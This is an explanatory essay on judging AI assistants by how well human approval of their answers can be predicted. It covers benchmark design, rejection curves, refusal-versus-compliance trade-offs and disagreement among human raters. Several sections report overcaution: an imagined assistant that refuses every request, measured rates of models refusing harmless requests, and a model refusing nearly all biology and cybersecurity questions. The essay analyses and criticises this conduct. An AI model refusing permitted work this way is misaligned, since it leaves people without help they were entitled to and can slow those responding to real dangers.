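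Accuracy on a standard benchmark isn't enough to show that a predictor is suitable. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the outputs being judged differ substantially from those in the benchmark. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict. But when the judges' scores were used to train other models, the verdict-only judges produced the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons. One possible explanation is that changes in the trained model's answers affect the two kinds of judge differently. The experiment can't confirm this, because the judges also differed in how they were trained, and another model, not people, rated the results.

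All these studies use predictors that read the finished answer. A predictor that reads only the request would avoid a bias toward a familiar writing style, but it still has to learn from past cases. If those cases come from an older version of the system, its forecasts may be wrong for the same reason an outdated judge's would be.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both systems should answer the same requests, and the same evaluators should judge the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Even an ideal predictor has some error when evaluators disagree, so a system judged by a more divided group will look less predictable. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate answers in the roles of 14 different people and trained a separate predictor for each role. Accuracy, measured by R² (the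 same as the Brier skill score when verdicts are yes or no), varied by role from 0.44 for a simulated child to 0.69 for a simulated student. Changing the prediction method while keeping the mix of roles fixed moved R² by a similar amount, from 0.35 to 0.58. Real people may differ more or less than these simulated ones.

The predictor should have the same information about each system and be trained on the same number of cases for each. Pacchiardi and colleagues fix the questions for training, validation and testing in advance, so every predictor has the same training questions and the same test questions. If one company has a million recorded verdicts and another has 10,000, an evaluator can sample 10,000 from each. The records should also be equally recent, given what Singh and colleagues found about outdated judges.

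Even with equal data, the ranking may depend on the type of predictor. Zhou and colleagues tested how well predictors could forecast the success of 15 language models on tasks unfamiliar to the predictors. One predictor used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. Its AUROC was 0.811 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.795 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so o1 looked more predictable. Another predictor, a fine-tuned Llama model, reversed the order, with 0.761 for o1 and 0.773 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both gaps are small and could be noise. An evaluator should try several types of predictor and trust a ranking only if most of them agree on it.

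Predictors shouldn't use internal activations unless they are available for every system in the comparison. Otherwise, an open model could look more predictable than a closed one just because the predictor had access to its activations. Pacchiardi and colleagues built baseline predictors that use only the text of the prompt, so the same method works for open models and for GPT-4o.

The comparison also needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two systems' mean errors. Since both systems answer the same requests, the evaluator should subtract one system's error from the other's on each request and calculate the interval from these differences. This paired comparison removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder to predict for both systems. Suppose there are 1,000 requests, each system's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between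 the two systems' errors is 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference is then about ±0.011, compared with ±0.018 if the evaluator ignores the pairing, so a difference of 0.015 would be statistically significant only in the paired comparison.

Skill scores and AUROC aren't simple averages, so calculating their intervals takes a slightly different method. The evaluator can draw a new sample of 1,000 requests from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate both systems' approval rates and scores. After the evaluator has done this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences between the two systems' scores is the interval. If the same person judged many of the answers, the evaluator should draw people instead of single requests, because one person's verdicts aren't independent.

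Sometimes the only available data come from separate deployments, where the systems serve different users. Suppose two companies deploy identical copies of the assistant that gets 90% approval on coding requests and 50% on legal ones. At the first company, 80% of requests are about coding, and at the second, 80% are legal. A predictor given only the kind of request gets a Brier score of 0.12 at the first company and 0.22 at the second, although the assistants are the same.

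Reweighting can correct this. The evaluator chooses a common mix, such as half coding and half legal, and weights each case by its target share divided by its actual share. At the first company, each coding request counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each legal request 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. Both assistants then have a Brier score of 0.17. The evaluator has to apply the same weights to the approval rates before calculating skill. Reweighting also reduces precision, because the rarer requests count for more. At either company, 1,000 weighted cases give only about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones.

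Reweighting can correct only for differences that the evaluator has recorded, and it needs enough cases of every kind from both deployments. Users may also have chosen an assistant because it suits them, so their approval reflects that choice as well as the assistant's behavior. The evaluator can avoid this problem by having both systems answer the same requests or by assigning users to a system at random.

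## Simple systems and systems that always fail

If an assistant refused every request, people might approve of 30 out of 1,000 refusals, because those requests were for something harmful, and disapprove of the rest. A predictor that gave every refusal a 3% chance of approval would get a Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029 and a log loss of 0.13. Assistant A, whose answers people approve of 80% of the time, had scores of 0.07 and 0.26. Ranking by prediction error would therefore put the assistant that refuses everything ahead of Assistant A, even though Assistant A is more useful.

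Skill scores don't reliably fix this. The predictor above has a skill of 0, but a sharper one could recognize most of the harmful requests. Suppose it predicts a 90% chance of approval for 30 of the refusals, and people approve of 27 of them. For the other 970, it predicts a 0.3% chance, and people approve of 3. The Brier score falls to 0.006 and the skill rises to 0.80, above A's 0.56, although the assistant is as useless as before.

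The refusing assistant at least never helps anyone do harm. A self-driving car that crashed on every trip would have a Brier score of 0 without that benefit. The forecast would still be useful, since the owner would know never to use the car, but it wouldn't make the car safe.

### Simple behavior and predictable success

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhou and colleagues, argues that simplicity makes a system's actions predictable, but not necessarily its success. Its example is the task of sending consumer complaints to five departments, where departments 1 to 5 should receive 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the complaints. The paper considers four classifiers for this task. A constant classifier sends every complaint to department 4, a random one picks a department with equal probability each time, a perfect one is always right, and the last is always wrong.

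Anyone can predict what the constant classifier will do, but predicting whether it will be right requires working out whether each complaint belongs to department 4. That is part of the classifier's job, but the classifier has learned nothing about complaints, so the predictor has to do it. The refusing assistant's behavior is also easy to predict, but predicting which 30 refusals people will approve of requires telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which the assistant never does.

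The table compares the predictability reported in the paper with the result of making the same guess about every complaint.

| Classifier | Complaints sent to the right department | Printed predictability | How often the best fixed guess is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (department 4) | 15% | 0.70 | 85% (guessing "wrong") |
| Random | 20% | 0.20 | 80% (guessing "wrong") |
| Perfect | 100% | 1.00 | 100% (guessing "right") |
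| Always wrong | 0% | 1.00 | 100% (guessing "wrong") |

The first two printed values don't fit the paper's definition of predictability, which is the probability that the best predictor in a chosen family correctly anticipates whether the classifier will be right. Here the family contains every computable predictor, including one that always predicts "wrong". The constant classifier's predictability therefore can't be below 0.85, and the random one's can't be below 0.80. The random classifier's is exactly 0.80, because every complaint has the same 20% chance of reaching the right department, so no predictor can do better than always predicting "wrong".

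The printed 0.70 comes from assuming that 30% of the uncertainty in the task is irreducible. That may be a reasonable limit on naming the right department out of five, but saying only whether the right department is number 4 is easier. The printed 0.20 equals the random classifier's success rate.

The main point still holds after the correction, because the perfect classifier and the always-wrong one are equally predictable. Randomness also still limits predictability. A predictor that learns to recognize complaints for department 4 can exceed 85% accuracy on the constant classifier, but it can't exceed 80% on the random one, however much it learns.

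The corrected figures also show how the base rate affects predictability. A constant classifier that sent everything to department 1 would be right 35% of the time, so a predictor that always predicted "wrong" would be correct 65% of the time. If the classifier sent everything to department 5 instead, it would be right only 5% of the time, and the same predictor would be correct 95% of the time. A predictor given only the classifier's success rate would therefore score best when the choice of department was worst. It would get a Brier score of 0.0475, the same as for system X, whose answers people approved of 95% of the time.

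### Scoring the model and the predictor together

*PredictaBoard* is the main attempt to build a benchmark that avoids this problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model that always failed would win if they scored only the predictor's error. They instead score each model and predictor as a pair, according to how much work an operator could safely give the model with that predictor's help:

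1. The predictor reads each prompt and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly.
2. The evaluator ranks the prompts by this estimate.
3. The evaluator refuses the prompts with the lowest estimates first, then gradually refuses more, and records the model's success rate on the prompts that remain.
4. Plotting this success rate against the share of prompts refused gives the rejection curve.
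5. The evaluator reads off the largest share of prompts that the operator could keep with an error rate of at most 5%, 10% or 20%.

The GPT-3 study that Zhou and colleagues describe gives one point on such a curve. Refusing about a fifth of requests, those with the lowest forecasts, raised the success rate on the rest from 55.2% to 69.2%.

The same method works for approval if disapproval is counted as an error. The next table applies it to the imaginary systems. When several requests have the same forecast, the operator chooses among them at random.

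| System | Approval rate | Brier score | Kept at 5% error | Kept at 10% error | Kept at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing assistant | 3% | 0.029 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusing assistant, sharper predictor | 3% | 0.006 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| A | 80% | 0.07 | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 0.16 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| X | 95% | 0.0475 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Y | 60% | 0.15 | 0% | 50% | 60% |

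The refusing assistant has the lowest Brier score but ranks last, because an operator could keep only about 3% of its requests even with the sharper predictor. X ranks first because it rarely fails, although nobody can predict when it will. The share kept therefore measures how much acceptable work an operator can get from a system. Predictability contributes to that share only when the success rate alone isn't high enough.

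Pacchiardi and colleagues give an example in which a less accurate model is more useful because its errors are easier to predict. One model has 50% accuracy, and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.029 (lower is better). The other has 66% accuracy, and its predictor has a score of 0.132. If the operator accepts an error rate of 20%, the less accurate model can handle a larger share of the prompts.

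The weaker model and the refusing assistant have the same Brier score, 0.029, for different reasons. The refusing assistant's score is low because people disapprove of nearly everything it does. For a model that is right half the time, always predicting 50% would give 0.25, so the weaker model's score means that its predictor separates most successes from most failures. The operator can keep the successes and refuse the rest. For the stronger model, always predicting 66% would give 0.224, and its predictor only lowers this to 0.132, which leaves many failures mixed in with the successes.

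The stronger model loses because its predictor is poor. With a perfect predictor and 20% errors allowed, an operator could keep 82.5% of the stronger model's prompts, compared with 62.5% of the weaker model's. A better predictor could therefore reverse the result without any change to either model. Accepting 34% errors would also reverse it, because the stronger model could then answer every prompt, while the weaker one could answer at most 76%.

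*PredictaBoard* paired each of 41 language models with 12 baseline predictors, which convert the text of a prompt into numbers and learn from the model's past results. It trained the predictors on one part of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and tested them on another part. It also tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as an out-of-distribution test, meaning one unlike anything in their training data. Both datasets have answer keys, so the predictors predict whether a model's answer is correct, not whether people would approve of it.

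On new MMLU-Pro questions, the best pairs of model and predictor did well when a 20% error rate was acceptable. According to the PredictaBoard website, the share of questions kept fell sharply at 10% and 5%, because the predictors had trouble anticipating the remaining failures. The best pairs always included a model with high average accuracy, but their ranking changed with the error threshold. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were lower and different pairs ranked highest.

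So far, a model's accuracy seems to matter more than how predictable its failures are, at least with simple predictors. A weak but predictable model overtaking a strong one is still more an illustration than a common finding. The out-of-distribution results also show that the best pair of model and predictor on familiar questions may not be the best on new ones, which makes it risky to choose a system by its rejection curve. Even the strictest threshold allows 50 errors in every 1,000 answers, which is far too many for high-risk uses.

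### How much refusal is acceptable

A rejection curve shows every possible trade-off between refusals and errors, but a ranking needs a single number from it, and choosing that number involves a value judgment. With 10% errors allowed, an operator can let Y handle half of its requests and B none. With 20% allowed, B can handle all of its requests and Y only 60%, so the ranking depends on the threshold. Using the area under the whole curve avoids picking a threshold, but it still fixes how much each part of the curve counts.

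Some combined scores make this judgment harder to see. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) merges a model's refusals of harmful and harmless requests into an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of its refusals that are of harmful requests. Suppose a test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. A model that refuses all 1,000 gets an F1 of 0.67, and so does a model that refuses 250 of the harmful requests and answers everything else. Few people would consider these two models equally good. F1 also depends on the mix of requests. With 9,500 harmless requests instead of 500, the first model's score would drop to about 0.10, while the second's would stay at 0.67.

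It helps to state openly how a score weighs refusals against answers. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index deliberately gives refusals more weight because it covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Someone choosing a model for a school or a security team might reasonably want a different weight, and would need to see the two rates separately.

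Plotting both rates makes that possible. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this for 21 open-weight models from earlier generations, using other language models to judge the answers. Five of their results on one benchmark were:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
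| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does better than Llama on both measures, and Airavata does worse than Llama, Qwen and Falcon on both, so these comparisons need no value judgment. Choosing between Qwen and Falcon does, because Falcon gives no unsafe answers but refuses many more harmless requests than Qwen. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, Falcon would be the better choice only for someone who considered an unsafe answer at least 54 times as bad as a needless refusal. If there were 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, an unsafe answer would have to be about 5,400 times as bad. These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

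An evaluator can do the same for approval by plotting each system's approval rate against its prediction error. The refusing assistant would stand out, with a low error and an approval rate of 3%. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention such plots when discussing the limits of their benchmark, along with metrics that assign penalties to errors and refusals.

### Excessive refusal in practice

Developers sometimes reduce risk by making a model do less, though no company sells an assistant that refuses everything. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also refused more harmless ones. For the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity and accepted that its filters would continue to block some harmless uses, though they blocked fewer than Fable 5's had at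 launch. Excessive refusals are concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic reported very low rates for Fable 5 on ordinary questions about the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

Needless refusals can make people less safe as well as less productive. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post on Cisco's security research blog, that restrictive models slow down security teams responding to an attack, while attackers face no such limits. Cisco has an interest in the issue because it sells security products, but the point holds for any refusal that leaves a dangerous problem unsolved. A score that treats every refusal as safe leaves out this harm.

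Refusing more doesn't reliably prevent unsafe answers. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers was practically zero (−0.03). Some models seemed to react to single words. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. A predictor could learn a crude rule like this and accurately forecast people's disapproval, which would lower the prediction error without making the model safer.

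Changing the training data can reduce excessive refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied why models confuse a question about where to shoot a good photo with one about shooting a person. They split the refusals used in safety training into a stock refusal statement and an explanation of why the request is harmful. The stock statements led models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level. At least some excessive refusal therefore results from how models are trained and isn't necessary for safety.

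How an evaluator counts refusals can change a system's score considerably. When safety filters block a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general test of ability, and that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so refusals in those subjects could be predicted from the subject alone.

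Whether such a fallback is acceptable depends on the alternative. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that users who have 5% of their requests sent to Opus, an older model, should compare this with having only Opus, because a version of Fable 5 with far fewer false alarms wasn't available. An evaluator who compares systems by approval has to decide whether to rate Fable 5 alone or the whole service. People may be happy with Opus's answer to a question that Fable 5 would have refused, but their approval would be weak evidence about Fable 5.

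## Disagreement among evaluators

The examples so far give each answer a single verdict, but two people who read the same answer often judge it differently. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even though the researchers left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such disagreement adds prediction error that even an ideal predictor can't remove without knowing who will judge each answer.

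### The disagreement floor

Suppose that a share $a$ of the people who might judge an answer would approve of it, and that the predictor gives a probability of approval $p$. If one of these people, picked at random, judges the answer, the expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -a\ln p-(1-a)\ln(1-p)$$

Adding and subtracting $a\ln a+(1-a)\ln(1-a)$ splits this into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \underbrace{-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)}_{\text{entropy of the verdicts}} + \underbrace{a\ln\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}}_{\text{distance from the true split}}$$

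The entropy measures how evenly people split, from 0 when everyone agrees to a maximum of about 0.69 when half approve and half don't. The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the predictor gives exactly the true share and positive otherwise. An ideal predictor's expected log loss therefore equals the entropy, which is the disagreement floor.

The Brier score splits in the same way:

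$$\mathbb{E}[B] = a(1-a)+(p-a)^2$$

| How evaluators split | Lowest possible Brier score | Lowest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80/20 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95/5 | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| Everyone agrees | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one assistant answers political questions and people split 50/50 on every answer, while another answers cooking questions and people split 95/5. Even with an ideal predictor for both, the political assistant looks about five times less predictable by Brier score and three and a half times less predictable by log loss. More information about the evaluators can reduce the lowest achievable error. In the earlier example of legal questions, giving the predictor information about which users were lawyers cut the best achievable Brier score from 0.17 to 0.09.

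The floor of 0.0475 is also the Brier score of system X, whose answers people approved of 95% of the time. If people agree about each of X's answers, a better predictor could in principle identify the 5% they disapprove of and reduce the error to 0. If they split 95/5 on every answer, no predictor could improve on 0.0475. One verdict per answer isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Early predictions, made before the system answers, have another source of unavoidable error. Imagine a system that responds to a request with one of two answers at random, one that everybody likes and one that nobody likes. Another system always gives the same answer, and it divides people evenly. The best early Brier score is 0.25 for both, although one system is erratic and the other is only divisive. If $a$ now varies with the answer, and $\bar a$ is its average over the answers a system might give, then

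$$\bar a(1-\bar a)=\mathbb{E}[a(1-a)]+\operatorname{Var}(a)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[a(1-a)]$ is the average disagreement about a given answer, and $\operatorname{Var}(a)$ measures how much approval varies across the system's answers. Estimating both requires several answers to each request and several verdicts on each answer.

### Why the floor can't simply be subtracted

Subtracting each system's estimated disagreement floor from its error can remove a real difference between systems, because a system's behavior partly determines how much people disagree. Suppose two assistants are asked whether a city should ban cars from its center. One argues for the ban, and 50% of people approve. The other explains the case for each side, and 90% approve. The best possible Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. Subtracting the floors from these scores leaves 0 for both, even though approval of the second assistant's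 answer is easier to predict.

Vague answers can also divide people. DICES is a dataset of 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated for safety by more than 100 people. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, reproduce a conversation from it in which a parent plans to hit a 14-year-old with a belt, and the chatbot replies that it isn't picking up on the user's vibe. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that people disagreed about evasive replies in this dataset. The experts who set the reference labels counted changing the subject as safe, but some other raters considered it unsafe because the chatbot seemed to accept what the user had said.

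Sometimes evaluators disagree because the request is ambiguous, but the system still chooses how to handle the ambiguity. In the data that Zhang and colleagues studied, one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt, as a real server would. Both readings are sensible, and a system that asked the user which one they meant might have avoided the disagreement.

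Disagreement can also be a warning. If 20 out of 100 people object to an answer about medication, they may dislike its tone, or they may be nurses who noticed a dangerous dose. Subtracting the floor treats both cases as noise. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that people will disagree about some actions even after long reflection, and that an AI system should then be cautious, either choosing an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or waiting while people deliberate further. Waiting isn't always possible. In one of the paper's examples, a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve one way or the other. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety either, since experts can all prefer the same answer and miss a danger in it.

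A better approach is to report how much evaluators disagree, on average, about each system's answers alongside that system's prediction error. If both systems answered the same requests, any difference in disagreement beyond sampling noise comes from how they answered.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons why people disagree about safety. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the instructions may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. The first calls for better training and quality control, the second for clearer instructions, and the third for a discussion of how to take different views into account.

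Collecting several verdicts on each answer shows how much people disagree, but not why. An evaluator can learn more in two further steps:

1. Ask the same people to judge some of the answers again a few weeks later. If they contradict themselves, the cause is carelessness or real uncertainty, not a settled difference in values.
2. Clarify the instructions and collect verdicts again. If people now agree more, the original instructions were ambiguous.

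Suppose two people disagree about an answer 50% of the time, and a person contradicts their own earlier verdict 10% of the time. Inconsistency then accounts for a fifth of the disagreement floor, measured by the Brier score, and stable differences between people account for the rest. If clearer instructions reduce disagreement between people to 30%, and self-contradiction stays at 10%, then unclear instructions accounted for 20 of the original 50 percentage points. Inconsistency accounts for another 10, and the remaining 20 probably reflect differences in values or knowledge.

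Consistency checks can miss bad ratings. A careless rater who approves of everything never contradicts themselves, so the evaluation should include some answers that are obviously good or bad. Raters can also misunderstand the task in a consistent way. In DICES, raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful.

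They found these raters by fitting a short list of rules to each person's verdicts and comparing it with a list fitted to the experts' labels. Each rule marks a conversation as unsafe if it has certain features, such as a user asking for advice and a chatbot changing the subject. In tests with language models acting as raters, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the verdicts. They are therefore useful for finding misunderstandings but miss a good deal of how a rater decides.

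Much of the disagreement about chatbot answers seems to be about taste. Zhang and colleagues found that over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as the answer's length or complexity, or an unclear request. Length was a factor in 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. The researchers sorted the disagreements into causes by hand, and agreed only moderately about which causes applied.

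Evaluators often disagree even when they are experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used. In MultiPref, two screened experts and two ordinary crowdworkers compared each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs.

### Predicting the majority, the distribution or each group

Predicting the majority verdict is the simplest option, but it hides how divided people are. If 60% of people approve of an answer, a panel of 101 people has about a 98% chance of approving it by majority vote. A predictor trained on such votes would learn to give answers like this a probability near 100%. If it gave 99%, its expected Brier score against one person's verdict would be 0.39 and its expected log loss would be 1.85. The best possible prediction, 60%, would have an expected Brier score of 0.24 and an expected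 log loss of 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were overconfident when people disagreed about two answers. The models favored one answer about as strongly as when people agreed. Training on every person's verdict instead of the majority's didn't fix this. The researchers then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. At telling divisive pairs from pairs that people agreed on, these models had an AUROC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

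Another option is to predict the share of people who will approve and compare it with the share in a panel. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to do this, so that they predict the distribution of people's preferences and not a single correct label. With a panel of $n$ people, the expected squared error is

$$(p-a)^2+\frac{a(1-a)}{n}$$

For an evenly divided population, the unavoidable part of the error falls from 0.25 with one person to 0.05 with five and 0.0025 with 100. This makes the score a much better test of the predictor. But as with subtracting the floor, the score no longer shows whether a system divides people, so the evaluator still has to report the splits separately.

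Recent studies suggest that language models can partly recognize which cases will divide people:

- In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions were less certain when the three human annotators agreed less.
- *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a person whose label was held out. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement was about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed and 0.66 where they didn't. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people.
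- *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason toward answers that a computer can check were significantly worse at predicting disagreement when people's verdicts varied widely. For models trained on human feedback, prompting them to reason step by step improved their predictions.

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared language models with 112 people who had each rated the same 350 DICES conversations. GPT-4's yes-or-no safety ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of the 112 people, compared with 0.51 for the median person. The average of three randomly chosen people did better, at 0.72. The averages of two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.95, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain GPT-4's remaining disagreement with the average. Most people marked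 27 conversations as unsafe that GPT-4 considered safe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-sounding advice on a sensitive matter, such as a medical or legal one. Predicting each group's verdict is harder than predicting the overall average.

Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two groups had rated a conversation as less safe, comparing white raters separately with Black, Asian and Latinx raters. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences. So although GPT-4 could estimate the average view fairly well, it could not reliably identify when one group saw more danger than another.

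By 2026 models had become only somewhat better at predicting disagreement among evaluators. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or nonbinary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. A single estimate from a model predicted women's average view about as accurately as the average verdict of three to five women. The best model's predictions of how women and men differed on each comment correlated at 0.34 with the actual differences, similar to the 0.27 to 0.35 that people achieved. For differences between men and nonbinary people, people predicting for their own group reached 0.31, while several models were below 0.08.

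Some of these failures occurred because models judged the comments instead of estimating how people would react. One model reasoned that a comment calling men trash wasn't aimed at nonbinary people and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but the true figure was 89%. Progress since GPT-4 is hard to measure exactly, because the two studies used different material and groups.

Even a predictor that worked well for every group would miss many individual differences. Movva and colleagues found that agreement with GPT-4 often varied about as much among people of the same race and gender as it did across the whole sample.

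### AI judges compared with human panels

Evaluators who can't afford a human panel often use an AI judge instead. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well this works for 70 one-page research proposals that student teams had written on 20 questions. Human reviewers and four AI models scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and ranked the proposals within each question. The study then compared each AI judge and each human reviewer with the human panel's average. In the table, Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

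| Judge | Average error in scores | Kendall's tau | Picked the panel's top proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.21 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.02 | 30% |

GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's than individual reviewers' scores were, but its ranking of the proposals matched the panel's less well than theirs did. Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as a reviewer's, but its ranking was almost unrelated to the panel's. This can happen because a judge that gives every proposal an average score makes only small errors without separating good proposals from bad ones.

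The gap between GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers may be smaller than it looks. The panel's average apparently includes the reviewer being compared with it, which makes reviewers seem to agree with the panel more than they do. With a panel of three, one reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.58 with the average even if the three reviewers' scores were unrelated. Comparing each reviewer with the average of the others would fix this. All four AI judges are also older than the best models now available, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

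GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to proposals that students had written with AI help than to those written without it, while human reviewers rated the two kinds almost equally. An approval predictor trained on GPT-4.1's scores could therefore favor systems whose answers resemble AI-assisted writing, even if people don't prefer those answers.

### What a human baseline proves

When there is no correct answer to compare with, evaluators sometimes ask whether an AI system disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use this comparison in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, two people independently score companies' bids for a government contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic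 bids, inconsistency was 2.8% between the AI and a person and 3.0% between two people, and the limit set in advance was 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the AI can safely replace one reviewer.

The difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to show that the AI is more consistent. The case study gives no formula for inconsistency, and 2.8% of 200 cases isn't a whole number. If the figures were simple shares of the 200 cases, the gap would be less than one case, and the 95% interval for the AI would run from about 1% to 6%, past the limit.

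Even with more data, matching the human baseline is easier than it sounds. Suppose 80% of people would approve of an answer. Two randomly chosen people disagree about it 32% of the time, because either of them may hold the minority view. An AI that always gives the majority view disagrees with a random person only 20% of the time, so it beats the human baseline without being a better judge than the people who hold that view. The baseline is also a weak test for an approval predictor, because using one person's verdict to predict another's gives an expected Brier score of 0.32, twice the lowest possible expected score of 0.16.

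Consistency also doesn't show that the decisions are good. If human reviewers tend to favor well-known companies and the AI does too, the AI and the reviewers will agree while treating new companies unfairly. Two independent reviewers are useful partly because one may notice what the other missed, and an AI that always sided with the typical reviewer would remove some of that protection. The comparison on 200 synthetic bids supports only the claim that replacing one reviewer with the AI didn't noticeably increase disagreement on cases like these.

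### Whose approval counts

Changing who judges the answers can change the results even if the systems stay the same. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2% of these pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers preferred opposite answers. A predictor that forecast every crowdworker choice correctly and with complete certainty would still have a Brier score of at least 0.09 against the experts' choices.

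Crowdworkers and experts produced the same overall ranking of six chatbots, but Jha cautions against relying much on this agreement. Switching groups typically changed a chatbot's win rate by about 2 percentage points, which is enough to reorder chatbots that are close together. Jha estimates a 28% chance that switching would move at least one chatbot in a ranking of six, and an 86% chance in a ranking of ten. Using an AI judge doesn't avoid the choice between groups, because all three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

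Counting every person's vote equally can leave a small group with little influence. If an answer insults a group that makes up 10% of users, and all of them disapprove while everyone else approves, the answer still has a 90% approval rate. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules learned from underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority, so that a system flags an answer if any group considers it unsafe. This protects minorities better but could lead to more needless refusals.

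*Position* (Rane, 2024) proposes judging AI systems by the "reasonable person" standard from American law. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have acted as the defendant did. This standard differs from average behavior, since a reasonable person wouldn't text while driving even if the average person sometimes does. To apply it to approval, evaluators would record whether a reasonable person would accept the system's behavior instead of whether they themselves like it. This could reduce disagreement caused by differences in taste, since evaluators can find an answer too long and still consider it reasonable.

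Some disagreement among evaluators would remain. Rane describes a case in which US Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether someone "carries" a gun if it is in their car. In another, from 1864, a contract named a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships had that name. The court found both readings reasonable and refused to enforce the contract.

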